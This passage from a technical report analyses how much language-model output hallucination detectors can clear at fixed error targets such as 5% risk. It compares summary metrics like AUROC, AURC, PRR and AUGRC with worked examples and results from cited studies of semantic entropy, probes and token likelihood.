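| 20% | 64.2% | 13.5% | 54.0% | 84.2% |
| 40% | 30.5% | 2.4% | 19.3% | 63.2% |

At a base error rate of 10%, the detector lets through more than two fifths of the hallucinations and still meets the target, because there are so few of them. At 40%, it can let through only one in 42, and a threshold that strict also withholds about 70% of the correct answers. Coverage therefore falls much faster than the ceiling as the base error rate rises.

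### When the scores are not normal

Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki call the two-normal model theoretical and say that it "is not observed in real life", particularly in small samples. Semantic entropy scores, for example, don't fit the model because they have a spike near zero that a bell curve lacks.

The curve's shape matters most at the low-risk end, where the operator clears output. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied *self-consistent* errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose meaning the model repeated in all 15 further samples. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 when the only errors in the test were inconsistent ones and 0.52 when they were all self-consistent. A classifier trained on the model's internal states had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.79 on the same two tests.

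Suppose, then, that a detector finds most hallucinations easy and cannot distinguish the rest from correct answers. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong as before. The detector has an AUROC of 0.9375 on 160 of them and 0.5 on the other 40. Its overall AUROC is the weighted average,

0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85

the same as in the worked example. However, the 40 undetectable hallucinations have the same scores as the 800 correct answers, so lowering the threshold removes both at the same rate. The selective risk can never fall below 40/840, or 4.8%. If the scores within each group are normal, the detector clears 27% of the output at 5% risk, half of the 54% in the two-normal model.

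This lowest reachable risk is a *risk floor*. With 50 undetectable hallucinations instead of 40, the floor would be 50/850, or 5.9%, and the detector would clear nothing at a 5% target. Its AUROC could still be 0.85 if it ranked the other 150 hallucinations well enough. The figures of 85%, 54% and 19% illustrate how strongly the base error rate matters, but they do not predict what a particular detector with an AUROC of 0.85 will clear.

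### Improving the generator or the detector

A company can clear more text by improving either the generator or the detector. In the two-normal model, reducing the base error rate from 20% to 10% raises coverage from 54% to 85% with the same detector. If the base error rate stays at 20%, even a perfect detector can clear only 84% of the text.

If the base error rate is 20% and the AUROC is 0.85, raising the AUROC to 0.90 would bring coverage to 68%. Cutting the base error rate to 15% instead would have almost exactly the same effect. Which change is easier depends on the system, but cutting the base error rate may well be easier if the operator can switch to a newer generator.

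Results from Phillips and colleagues illustrate how a better detector can offset lower model accuracy. Qwen3 4B answered 52.3% of their trivia questions correctly, and its best detector, a combination of semantic entropy and a trained classifier, had an AUROC of 0.910. Ministral 8B answered 71.5% correctly, but its best detector had an AUROC of only 0.823. Under the two-normal assumption, both systems would clear about 27% of their answers at 5% risk. That 27% is calculated, and measured coverage could differ because the real scores are not normal.

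All of this assumes that the AUROC stays fixed as the generator improves, which the findings of Tan and colleagues give reason to doubt. They compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A better generator's remaining errors may therefore be harder to detect on average.

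If a better generator corrected 100 of the 160 easy errors in the example with 40 undetectable hallucinations, and none of the hard ones, the base error rate would drop to 10%. The AUROC would also drop, from 0.85 to 0.76, because 40 of the remaining 100 hallucinations would be undetectable. Coverage at 5% risk would still rise from 27% to 77%, because the risk floor would fall from 4.8% to 4.3%, leaving far more room below the target. Someone who tracked only the AUROC would conclude that the system had become worse.

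A more accurate generator is not always the better choice, though. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 image classifiers, using each network's highest output value as its confidence score. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not keep its error rate below 5% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL made too many of its mistakes with high confidence, so it was the worse choice for a strict error target. The same could happen with two language models, and an operator can find out only by drawing the risk-coverage curve for each generator together with its detector.

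### Moving a coverage figure to another system

A report that a detector "clears 85% of output at 5% risk" is of little use unless it also gives the generator's error rate in the test. In the two-normal model, a detector that clears 85% when the generator is wrong 10% of the time would clear 54% for a customer whose generator is wrong 20% of the time, and 19% for one whose generator is wrong 40% of the time. A developer can also make a detector look better by testing it on easier questions.

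If the customer copies the threshold along with the detector, coverage hardly changes, but the error rate in the cleared output rises. The threshold that gives 5% risk at a base error rate of 10% clears 90.0% of correct answers and 42.6% of hallucinations. If those shares stay the same, a generator with 20% errors would have 80% coverage and a selective risk of 10.6%, and one with 40% errors would have 71% coverage and a risk of 24%. An operator who watched only coverage would see it fall from 85% to 80% and might not suspect that the error rate had doubled.

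The base error rate also varies within a single system, as it did for Ministral 8B, so a coverage figure measured on trivia would be misleading for anyone whose customers ask mostly about medicine.

The definition of success can have as large an effect as the subject. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applied risk-coverage curves to a system that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements by ranking candidates in a database. The system's top candidate was correct for 13.1% of the test cases, and the correct molecule was among its top 20 for 47.6%. At 5% risk, an operator who needs the exact molecule can therefore clear at most 14% of cases, while one who can use a list of 20 can clear at most 50%.

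### From a 5% target to a 1% target

A target of 1% allows one wrong answer for every 99 correct ones, which makes the limit on b/s 5.2 times as strict as at 5%, whatever the base error rate. The ceiling drops only slightly. At a base error rate of 20%, a perfect detector could clear 80.8% of the output, compared with 84.2% at the 5% target.

The detector with an AUROC of 0.85 loses most of its coverage:

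| Base error rate | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 31.6% |
| 20% | 54.0% | 11.9% |
| 40% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

At a base error rate of 20%, the system would clear 119 of 1,000 answers, including about one hallucination. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.95 to clear roughly as much at 1% risk as this detector clears at 5%.

How steeply coverage falls as the error target tightens depends on the detector. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and has the same confidence in every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it is always more confident when it is right. With a 5% target, an investor could act on every prediction from A and about 42% of those from B. With a 4% target, A becomes useless because its confidence scores don't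 show which predictions to drop. The investor could still act on the 40% of B's predictions that are correct, at any target down to zero.

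## Which summary numbers predict coverage at a fixed risk?

Papers on hallucination detection usually report a single number that averages a detector's performance over many thresholds. This average is useful to developers comparing detectors, because future users may accept different error rates. But an operator with a target error rate of 5% has to guess coverage from it.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

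In the 20-answer example, detector A puts the four hallucinations at ranks 12, 16, 18 and 20. Detector B scores the same answers and puts the hallucinations at ranks 9, 18, 19 and 20.

With four hallucinations and 16 correct answers, AUROC is calculated from 64 pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. Detector A scores the four hallucinations higher than 11, 14, 15 and 16 of the correct answers, respectively. Detector B scores them higher than 8, 16, 16 and 16. Both sets of counts add up to 56, so both detectors have an AUROC of 56/64, or 0.875.

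At a 5% target, A clears 11 answers (55% coverage) and B clears eight (40%), because B's error at rank 9 keeps its risk above 5% at every higher coverage. At a 6% target, A still clears 11, but B clears 17 (85%), of which one is wrong (5.9% risk). Raising the target by one percentage point therefore changes which detector the operator should choose.

This reversal remains if each answer becomes a block of 50 similar answers, so the small sample doesn't cause it. The AUROC stays at 0.875, and coverage is 58% for A and 42% for B at the 5% target, and 59% for A and 85% for B at the 6% target. The two-normal model, which uses only the AUROC and the base error rate, would predict 61% for both detectors at 5% risk, which is close to A's 58% but far above B's 42%.

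### AURC and the weight of a confident error

AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. On a test set of N answers, it is the mean of the N selective risks after clearing one answer, two answers and so on up to N. This is how it is computed in the *risk_cov_curve* source code of LM-Polygraph, a software framework for measuring how uncertain language models are about their outputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses the framework to compare methods for measuring this uncertainty on eleven tasks.

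The 20 selective risks add up to 1.066 for detector A and 1.191 for B. Dividing by 20 gives AURCs of 0.053 and 0.060. A therefore has the better AURC, but B is the better choice when the target is 6% rather than 5%.

The two detectors differ on AURC because it penalises an error more heavily the earlier the system clears it. A hallucination at rank t adds 1/k to the selective risk at every step k from t to N, so its contribution is

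(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

In the example, an error at rank 20 contributes 0.0025, and an error at rank 1 would contribute 0.18, 72 times as much. The error at rank 9 contributes 0.044 of B's total of 0.060.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that with unlimited data this weight becomes −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs on which the detector is no more confident than on the one in question. Since 1 − G is the coverage c at which the system first clears that output, the weight is also ln(1/c). An error first cleared at 50% coverage has a weight of 0.69, one at 10% has 2.3, and one at 1% has 4.6. The weights average 1 over all outputs, so AURC is the base error rate with the errors reweighted by confidence.

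The usual estimate of the true AURC from a finite test set is the mean described above. An alternative replaces each sum of fractions with a logarithm and gives slightly lower values, 0.052 for A and 0.058 for B. Zhou and colleagues prove that such estimates are generally biased but approach the true value as the test set grows.

A few answers can dominate the estimate, which is probably the larger worry for an operator. With a base error rate of 20%, a perfect detector has an AURC of about 0.021. In a test of 1,000 answers, one additional error at rank 1 would raise that by 0.007, or about a third.

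### Excess AURC

AURC depends on the generator as well as the detector. To remove the generator's effect, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed excess AURC in 2018, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. A perfect ranking puts the four hallucinations last and has an AURC of 0.026, so the excess is 0.027 for A and 0.033 for B. The subtraction never changes the order of detectors tested on the same answers.

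Excess AURC doesn't fully remove the generator's influence either, as Traub and colleagues note, citing several earlier papers. For example, a detector that scores answers at random has an AURC equal to the base error rate p, while a perfect detector's is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on a large test set. The random detector's excess AURC is therefore 0.095 at a base error rate of 10%, 0.179 at 20% and 0.306 at 40%. The detector is equally useless at all three rates, but its excess AURC is about three times as high at 40% as at 10%.

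### Three versions of the prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects this by measuring a detector on a scale from random to perfect. It starts from a curve of the average quality of the answers that remain after the system rejects a growing share of them. *ReDAct* (2026) gives the formula as

PRR = (area for the detector − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

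A random detector has a PRR of 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. When the labels are binary and the curve covers every rejection rate, the area under it is 1 − AURC. The PRR is then (0.947 − 0.8)/(0.974 − 0.8), or 0.85, for detector A and 0.81 for detector B.

Some papers use only the part of the curve where the system rejects up to half of the answers. The reasons given are that rejecting more than half is usually impractical (*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, 2025) and that heavy rejection inflates the quality of the remaining answers (*ReDAct*). LM-Polygraph's *pred_rej_area* code lets the user choose the limit. With a limit of 50%, the PRR is 0.63 for A and 0.69 for B. The order reverses because the limit excludes coverages of 45% and 50%, where B's error at rank 9 raises the risk most.

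The two detectors tie under the original definition, which treats rejected answers as error-free and keeps them in the average, so the curve shows generalized risk instead of selective risk. Later work usually cites *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) for this definition. Random rejection produces a sloping line on this curve, whereas an ordinary accuracy-rejection curve would be flat, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes. With right-or-wrong labels, the ratio simplifies to 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.75 for both detectors.

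*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes PRR over the full range and sets the quality to 1 when no answers remain. Because papers differ in such details, two of them can report different PRRs for the same detector on the same answers. PRR also works with graded quality scores, such as those for translations, but these don't show what share of the cleared outputs are wrong, so the operator would still have to decide which scores count as errors.

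### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose the area under the *generalized* risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It averages the share of all outputs that are both cleared and wrong, and lower is better. In the 20-answer example, the cleared errors at each of the 20 steps add up to 18 for both detectors. Dividing by 20 answers to get the share, and by 20 steps to get the average, gives both an AUGRC of 18/400, or 0.045.

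For right-or-wrong labels, they derive an identity that links AUGRC to AUROC and the generator's accuracy, acc:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

We can see why the formula holds by drawing two outputs at random and using the first one's risk score as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second output is wrong and scores below that threshold. If the first output is correct, a wrong second output scores lower with probability 1 − AUROC, which gives the first term. If both are wrong, the second scores lower half the time, which gives the second term.

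With an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.875, the identity gives 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.040. The direct count gave 0.045 because it averages over 20 discrete steps instead of a smooth curve. The gap is (1 − acc)/(2N), so it would be 0.0001 with 1,000 answers.

The identity implies that, for a fixed set of answers, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC also depends on the generator's error rate, and combining error rate and ranking quality in one number hides information that an operator needs. A system with a base error rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.875 has an AUGRC of 0.040, as does a system with a base error rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.611. In the two-normal model, the first would clear 61% of its output at 5% risk and the second about a tenth.

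| Measure | Detector A (ranks 12, 16, 18, 20) | Detector B (ranks 9, 18, 19, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| PRR, full range | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| PRR, up to 50% rejected | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| PRR, original definition | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 55% | 40% |
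| Coverage at 6% risk | 55% | 85% |

The better detector changes between the last two rows of the table while each average stays the same, so no average could have predicted the better detector in each row.

### How much should confident errors count?

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to high-confidence errors. They want a measure to improve whenever the generator's accuracy or the detector's ranking improves and the other stays the same, which AURC doesn't always do. In one of their constructed examples, with 20 predictions, one system had lower accuracy and lower AUROC than a second but a better AURC, because the second made one error with very high confidence.

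They found the same thing with real images. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained to produce its own confidence score with another whose score came from repeated runs with random parts switched off. The first had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the second had the better AURC because a handful of the first network's 446 errors were made with high confidence. Many of the confidently misclassified images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may also amplify labelling mistakes. This is a concern when testing hallucination detectors, because the labels are often less reliable than those on CIFAR-10.

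To see how often the choice of measure matters, they ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. The rankings were fairly stable across 500 resamplings of the test data, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences. The experiment can't show which measure would lead an operator to the better choice, and it included no language models.

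There is good reason to worry about confident errors when the target is strict, because they remain after the operator has lowered the threshold as far as is practical and so determine the risk floor. B's error at rank 9 reduces its coverage at the 5% target. Under AUROC and AUGRC, B makes up for that error by moving two others from ranks 16 and 18 to 18 and 19. This doesn't increase coverage at the 5% target, because those answers would go to a reviewer in either case. AURC penalises the early error more than it rewards the later improvement, which is closer to this operator's interests.

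But AURC's weights don't match the operator's either. Once the threshold is fixed, every cleared error counts equally towards selective risk, whatever its risk score, and errors in the review queue don't count. AURC penalizes an error more the lower its risk score. In a test of 1,000 answers, about 69% of its penalty for an error at rank 1 (the lowest risk score) comes from coverages of 10% or less, and an operator who could clear so little would probably not use a detector. I therefore think the argument about confident errors is a reason to look at the low-risk part of the curve, but only a weak reason to use AURC.

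Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, not as a replacement for coverage at 5% risk. They keep selective risk for judging a system at a fixed threshold. If some coverages are irrelevant to an application, they suggest computing the area over only part of the curve. That would help, but the result would then depend on where that part begins, as it does for the PRR with a 50% limit.

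### What current tests report

AUROC remains the usual summary number. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a common test for 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, program code and tool use, with AUROC as the main measure. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The paper also reports each detector's running time, which matters to an operator who has to score every output.

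Working out coverage at 5% risk from these AUROCs also requires the base error rate, the shape of the curve, and a decision about how to treat abstentions, which the benchmark leaves out of the calculation. The team has published its code and data, so someone who reran a detector could draw the whole curve from the scores and labels.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) lists AUROC, PRR and the area under the precision-recall curve as common measures. It mainly uses PRR, on the grounds that PRR is robust to differences in the share of wrong answers. The precision-recall curve describes the answers that a detector flags, so it gives little information about errors among the cleared ones. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports AUROC first and adds PRR in an appendix. On one Llama 2 model, a simple entropy score had a PRR of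 0.83 on one dataset and 0.11 on a set of school mathematics problems. Although PRR is normalised, a detector's score on one kind of question evidently doesn't transfer to another.

In the example with 40 undetectable hallucinations, AUROC fell while the system as a whole improved, and the same thing happens with real models. Zhang and colleagues trained three language models to answer factual questions more accurately and tested four confidence scores on each model before and after training, using three datasets. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. AURC improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, score and dataset, in many of them even though AUROC fell.

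### A limit on false alarms

Some researchers replace the average with performance at a single threshold. This is closer to what an operator needs, but they don't always fix the same quantity. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fix the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct answers that the detector flags as hallucinations, and measure recall, the share of hallucinations that it catches. In their setting, a false alarm makes the system regenerate the answer, which takes time and computing power, so they want a rate of 1% or less.

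One study tested whether a language model used as a detector does better if it reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. For Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, it also tended to raise AUROC, but when the limit on false alarms was strict, the model caught more hallucinations without reasoning. In a related task, detecting unsafe text, a fine-tuned model caught 40.0% of unsafe cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

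Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. As the model reasons, its probabilities move towards 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, so no threshold separates its mistakes from its correct verdicts. On questions about Covid-19, however, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without, and averaging the two scores raised the detection rate to 79.2%.

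A 1% false-alarm limit caps the share of correct answers sent to review, but it doesn't limit the share of cleared answers that are wrong, as a 5% limit on selective risk does. If s is the share of correct answers cleared and b is the share of hallucinations cleared, the false-alarm rate is 1 − s and recall is 1 − b.

The averages for a fine-tuned detector with reasoning, taken across six hallucination datasets, show how far apart the two can be. At its default threshold, it flagged 17.3% of the correct answers and caught 82.9% of the hallucinations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 35.4%. Applying these averages to a generator with a base error rate of 20% gives a rough comparison:

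| Threshold | Correct answers cleared | Hallucinations cleared | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 82.7% | 17.1% | 70% | 4.9% |
| 1% false alarms | 99.0% | 64.6% | 92% | 14.0% |

The default threshold would meet a 5% risk target, but Chegini and colleagues consider its false alarms far too numerous. The threshold they prefer would miss that target by a wide margin.

The two constraints also depend on opposite ends of the ranking. Correct answers with very high risk scores reduce recall at a strict false-alarm limit, while hallucinations with very low scores reduce coverage at a fixed risk. Reasoning pushed scores towards both extremes, so it may well reduce coverage at 5% risk too, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't measure that.

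### Models that give one point instead of a curve

AURC and the other averages can only be computed from scores that rank the outputs. A model trained to abstain gives only one point on the risk-coverage plot, so Zhang and colleagues compare its risk with a detector's at the same coverage, which they call *matched coverage*.

Their results on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-7B show why this is necessary. R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say it doesn't know, answered 48.6% of the questions and got 12.2% of those answers wrong. TruthRL answered 72.7% and got 16.2% of those wrong. R-Tuning had the lower risk, but it did worse than simply thresholding the original model's answers by semantic entropy, which gave a risk of only 8.5% at the same coverage. TruthRL did considerably better than this baseline, which had a risk of 22.1% at TruthRL's coverage.

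Matched coverage gives a fair comparison at one point, but the trained model's abstention rate sets that point, which may be far from the operator's target. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five percentage points. With Qwen3-8B on the trivia questions, all three versions answered between 77% and 79%, with risks between 15% and 17%. An operator could add a detector to withhold more answers, but the curve would stop at the model's own coverage, because the model has already declined to answer the remaining questions.

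Zhang and colleagues suggest training the model only for accuracy and using a separate detector to decide when to withhold an answer. When the detector was a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input, this approach had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons at matched coverage, and its risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower across all 27. The threshold also remained adjustable. When they used semantic entropy with Qwen3-8B and lowered coverage on the trivia questions to 60%, the risk fell to 5.3%, close to a 5% target that none of the three TruthRL versions came near.

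## How much output can current detectors clear?

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested eight detectors on a small model's answers to 10,705 questions. The best detector cleared 62% of the answers at 5% risk. Another cleared only 0.2%, although its AUROC was 0.74. Much of this difference comes from how the detectors compute their scores.

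### How detectors make their scores

The cheapest method uses the probability that the language model gives each token as it writes. Alves and Vermeersch take the geometric mean over the N tokens of the answer,

confidence = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

so a long answer does not score badly just because it is long. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71. It matters which tokens go into the mean. Their model wrote each answer inside a fixed template, followed by a sentence of explanation. The score had an AUROC of 0.80 when they used only the tokens of the answer and 0.64 when they used everything the model had written.

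Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model that hesitates between "1813" and "in 1813" spreads its probability over both, though it is sure of the year. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. In the version that Phillips and colleagues used, the model first writes the answer that the user would see, with very little randomness. It then writes ten more answers to the same question with more randomness. A second, smaller model compares these ten and puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. If qᵢ is the share of the ten answers in group i, the risk score is

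entropy = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If they split by meaning into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The method requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them. It also produces many ties, because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes and the score therefore has at most 42 values.

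A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for every token. It is trained on answers already labelled right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch's probe takes the 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer at the end of the answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. Training it took less than two minutes once they had stored the hidden states.

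Phillips and colleagues use the hidden state from just before the answer begins, so a system can send a question to a person without writing an answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, also score the question alone. They argue that a single right-or-wrong label is a poor training target because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. They instead train the probe on the share of ten sampled answers that are wrong. On SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage, this raised the AUROC for all five models they tested. The largest gain was from 0.732 to 0.780 and the smallest was from 0.852 to 0.857. Their best score from the question alone was still about 4% lower on average than their best score that also used the answer,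 and about 7% lower on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several places.

A company that can use a model only through a paid service usually can't see the model's hidden states. For this case, Alves and Vermeersch trained classifiers on the text alone. A separate model turns the passage, the question and the answer into lists of numbers, and the classifier uses these to predict whether the answer is correct.

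The remaining method is to ask a language model, either the one that wrote the answer or a different one, whether the answer is right. The model can write a probability or reply "True" or "False". If it replies "True" or "False", the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True", which can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

### Wrong answers that come out the same every time

Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 biomedical questions from a collection called BioASQ and 1,000 medical exam questions, and a language model labelled the answers. They also combined the two scores with a logistic regression. These are the AUROCs on the trivia questions:

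| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined | Rank correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

Neither method was best for every model. The correlations are moderate, so each score seems to contain information that the other lacks.

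Semantic entropy was weaker on Qwen because many of Qwen's answers, including self-consistent errors, had near-zero entropy. The probe gave many of these errors higher risk scores than the correct answers.

Such errors create a risk floor, because every threshold clears either all the zero-entropy answers or none of them. Suppose 60 of 150 test answers have zero entropy and nine of those 60 are wrong. The curve then starts at 40% coverage and 15% risk. To lower the risk to 5%, the operator would need to clear 180 answers with no more errors, but the test has only 150. The operator therefore can't clear anything at a 5% target, however well the detector ranks the other 90 answers.

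More samples would remove some of these ties. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, ten samples will all agree 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while 50 samples will almost never all agree. But drawing 50 samples takes five times as much compute, and extra samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Phillips and colleagues found that, for Ministral's answers to the biomedical questions, about half of which were correct, the entropy-based scores never brought the error rate among cleared answers below 15% at any useful coverage. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered that minimum and improved the excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114, but it reduced the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791. Choosing between the two scores by AUROC would therefore favor semantic entropy alone, which does worse at strict error targets.

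Phillips and colleagues set the limit for a "high-trust" system at 15% risk, three times the 5% target used in this report, and they report no coverage at 5%. Under the two-normal model, semantic entropy would clear about 5% of Ministral's biomedical answers at 5% risk. That is seven or eight of the 150 answers in the test set, too few to measure an error rate of 5%.

### How far the error rate lands from the target

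An operator who sets a threshold for 5% risk also wants to know what the risk will be on new answers. Phillips and colleagues measure this with the *target calibration error*. For each target α between 5% and 30%, they choose the largest threshold that meets the target on a calibration set, apply it to a separate test set, and record how far the selective risk there is from α. The target calibration error is the average distance:

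TCE = average over α of |selective risk on the test set − α|

For Ministral's biomedical answers, the TCE was 0.187 with token likelihood, 0.071 with semantic entropy, and 0.061 with semantic entropy and the probe combined. Even in the best case, the error rate missed its target by an average of six percentage points. The TCE counts risks of 1% and 9% as equally bad misses of a 5% target, although only the second would be a problem for the operator. It also averages over targets up to 30%, so it doesn't show how far off the system was at 5%.

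Some of the error comes from the small test sets. Phillips and colleagues used 70% of each set of 1,000 questions for training, which left 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. If a threshold clears half of the test answers, each error among those 75 changes the measured risk by 1.3 percentage points. Even if the true risk were 5%, the measured risk would typically be off by about 2.5 points. The lowest TCE in the study, 0.029, may therefore be mostly noise.

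The highest values occur when no threshold meets a target, because the calculation then uses the base error rate in place of the selective risk. Gemma got 83% of the medical exam questions wrong, so a system that cleared nothing at any target would have a TCE of about 0.65. The measured value was 0.657 for the probe and for every combination.

### Does a second score help?

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves on entropy alone. This holds for token likelihood, where the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. With semantic entropy, however, it raised the AUROC in only five of the 12 and lowered the TCE in only five. On the trivia questions, the average TCE fell from 0.084 to 0.053, but only because Gemma's fell from 0.215 to 0.057. The average across the other models rose. Qwen's TCE rose from 0.045 to 0.077 even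 though its AUROC improved.

The combined score did worst on Ministral's answers to the medical exam questions, with an AUROC of 0.628. Semantic entropy alone had 0.772 and the probe alone 0.569, only slightly better than chance, so the logistic regression had evidently given the probe too much weight. A likely reason is that Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the regression on the same 700 answers. A probe performs better on the answers it was trained on than on new ones, which inflates its weight in the regression. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. An operator with more labelled answers could train the regression on a separate set.

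### A probe that clears 62%

Alves and Vermeersch report coverage at fixed error rates, which Phillips and colleagues do not. They tested one model, a compressed version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. About 98% of the 10,705 test questions came from SQuAD and the rest from TruthfulQA. An answer to a SQuAD question counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or closely overlapped with one. By this rule, 81% of the answers were correct, so a perfect detector could reach at most 85% coverage.

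The last column of the table is calculated from the two-normal model. "Laya" is an open model built to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability.

| Detector | AUROC | Coverage at 10% risk | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 3% risk | Predicted at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 65% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 41% |
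| Text classifier (XGBoost) | 0.80 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Token likelihood | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Text classifier (linear) | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 41% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Gemma judging its answer afterwards | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Gemma stating a probability with its answer | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

With the probe, the system would clear about 6,650 answers, of which about 330 would be wrong. The other 4,050 or so would go to reviewers, and 43% of those answers would be wrong.

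Alves and Vermeersch chose these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, so the figures could be too optimistic. They checked this by dividing the answers into ten parts, choosing the threshold on nine and applying it to the tenth. Averaged over the ten parts, the probe's coverage at 5% risk was 61.9%, practically the same as before, and its cleared answers still met the target. However, the check used more than 10,000 labelled answers, and an operator with a few hundred could not count on the same stability.

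### Why four detectors with similar AUROCs cleared so little

At 10% risk, the two-normal model predicts roughly how much output the first six detectors in the table cleared. Its predictions are 84% for the probe, 73% for each of the four detectors with an AUROC of 0.80, and 60% for Laya. At 5% risk, the model still fits the probe but overestimates the other five, by a factor of about two for the one that cleared the most and about a hundred for Laya.

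A small group of errors with very low risk scores would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example with 40 undetectable hallucinations. Alves and Vermeersch also explain it this way, saying that the other detectors rank some wrong answers among their most trusted. The probe has some of these errors too. At 3% risk, it cleared 38%, while the two-normal model predicts 50% coverage.

Some of these confident errors may be correct answers that the program labelled wrong. When Alves and Vermeersch graded each answer against a single reference instead of all those SQuAD supplies, the share counted as correct fell from 81% to 74%. So for at least 7% of the answers, the label depended on whether another annotator had used similar words. Some correct answers presumably matched none of the references. A probe trained on labels from the same program can learn which phrasings the program rejects,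 while token likelihood and Laya cannot. This might explain part of the probe's lead, although the text classifiers were trained on the same labels and still cleared far less.

The last two rows of the table have a different problem, tied scores. When Gemma gave a probability with its answer, it used only eight values for all 10,705 answers, and when it judged the answer in a separate step, it used 13. Most answers shared one value, so the operator could clear either nearly everything or nearly nothing. With Gemma as judge, the operator could clear the same 0.5% of answers at all three targets.

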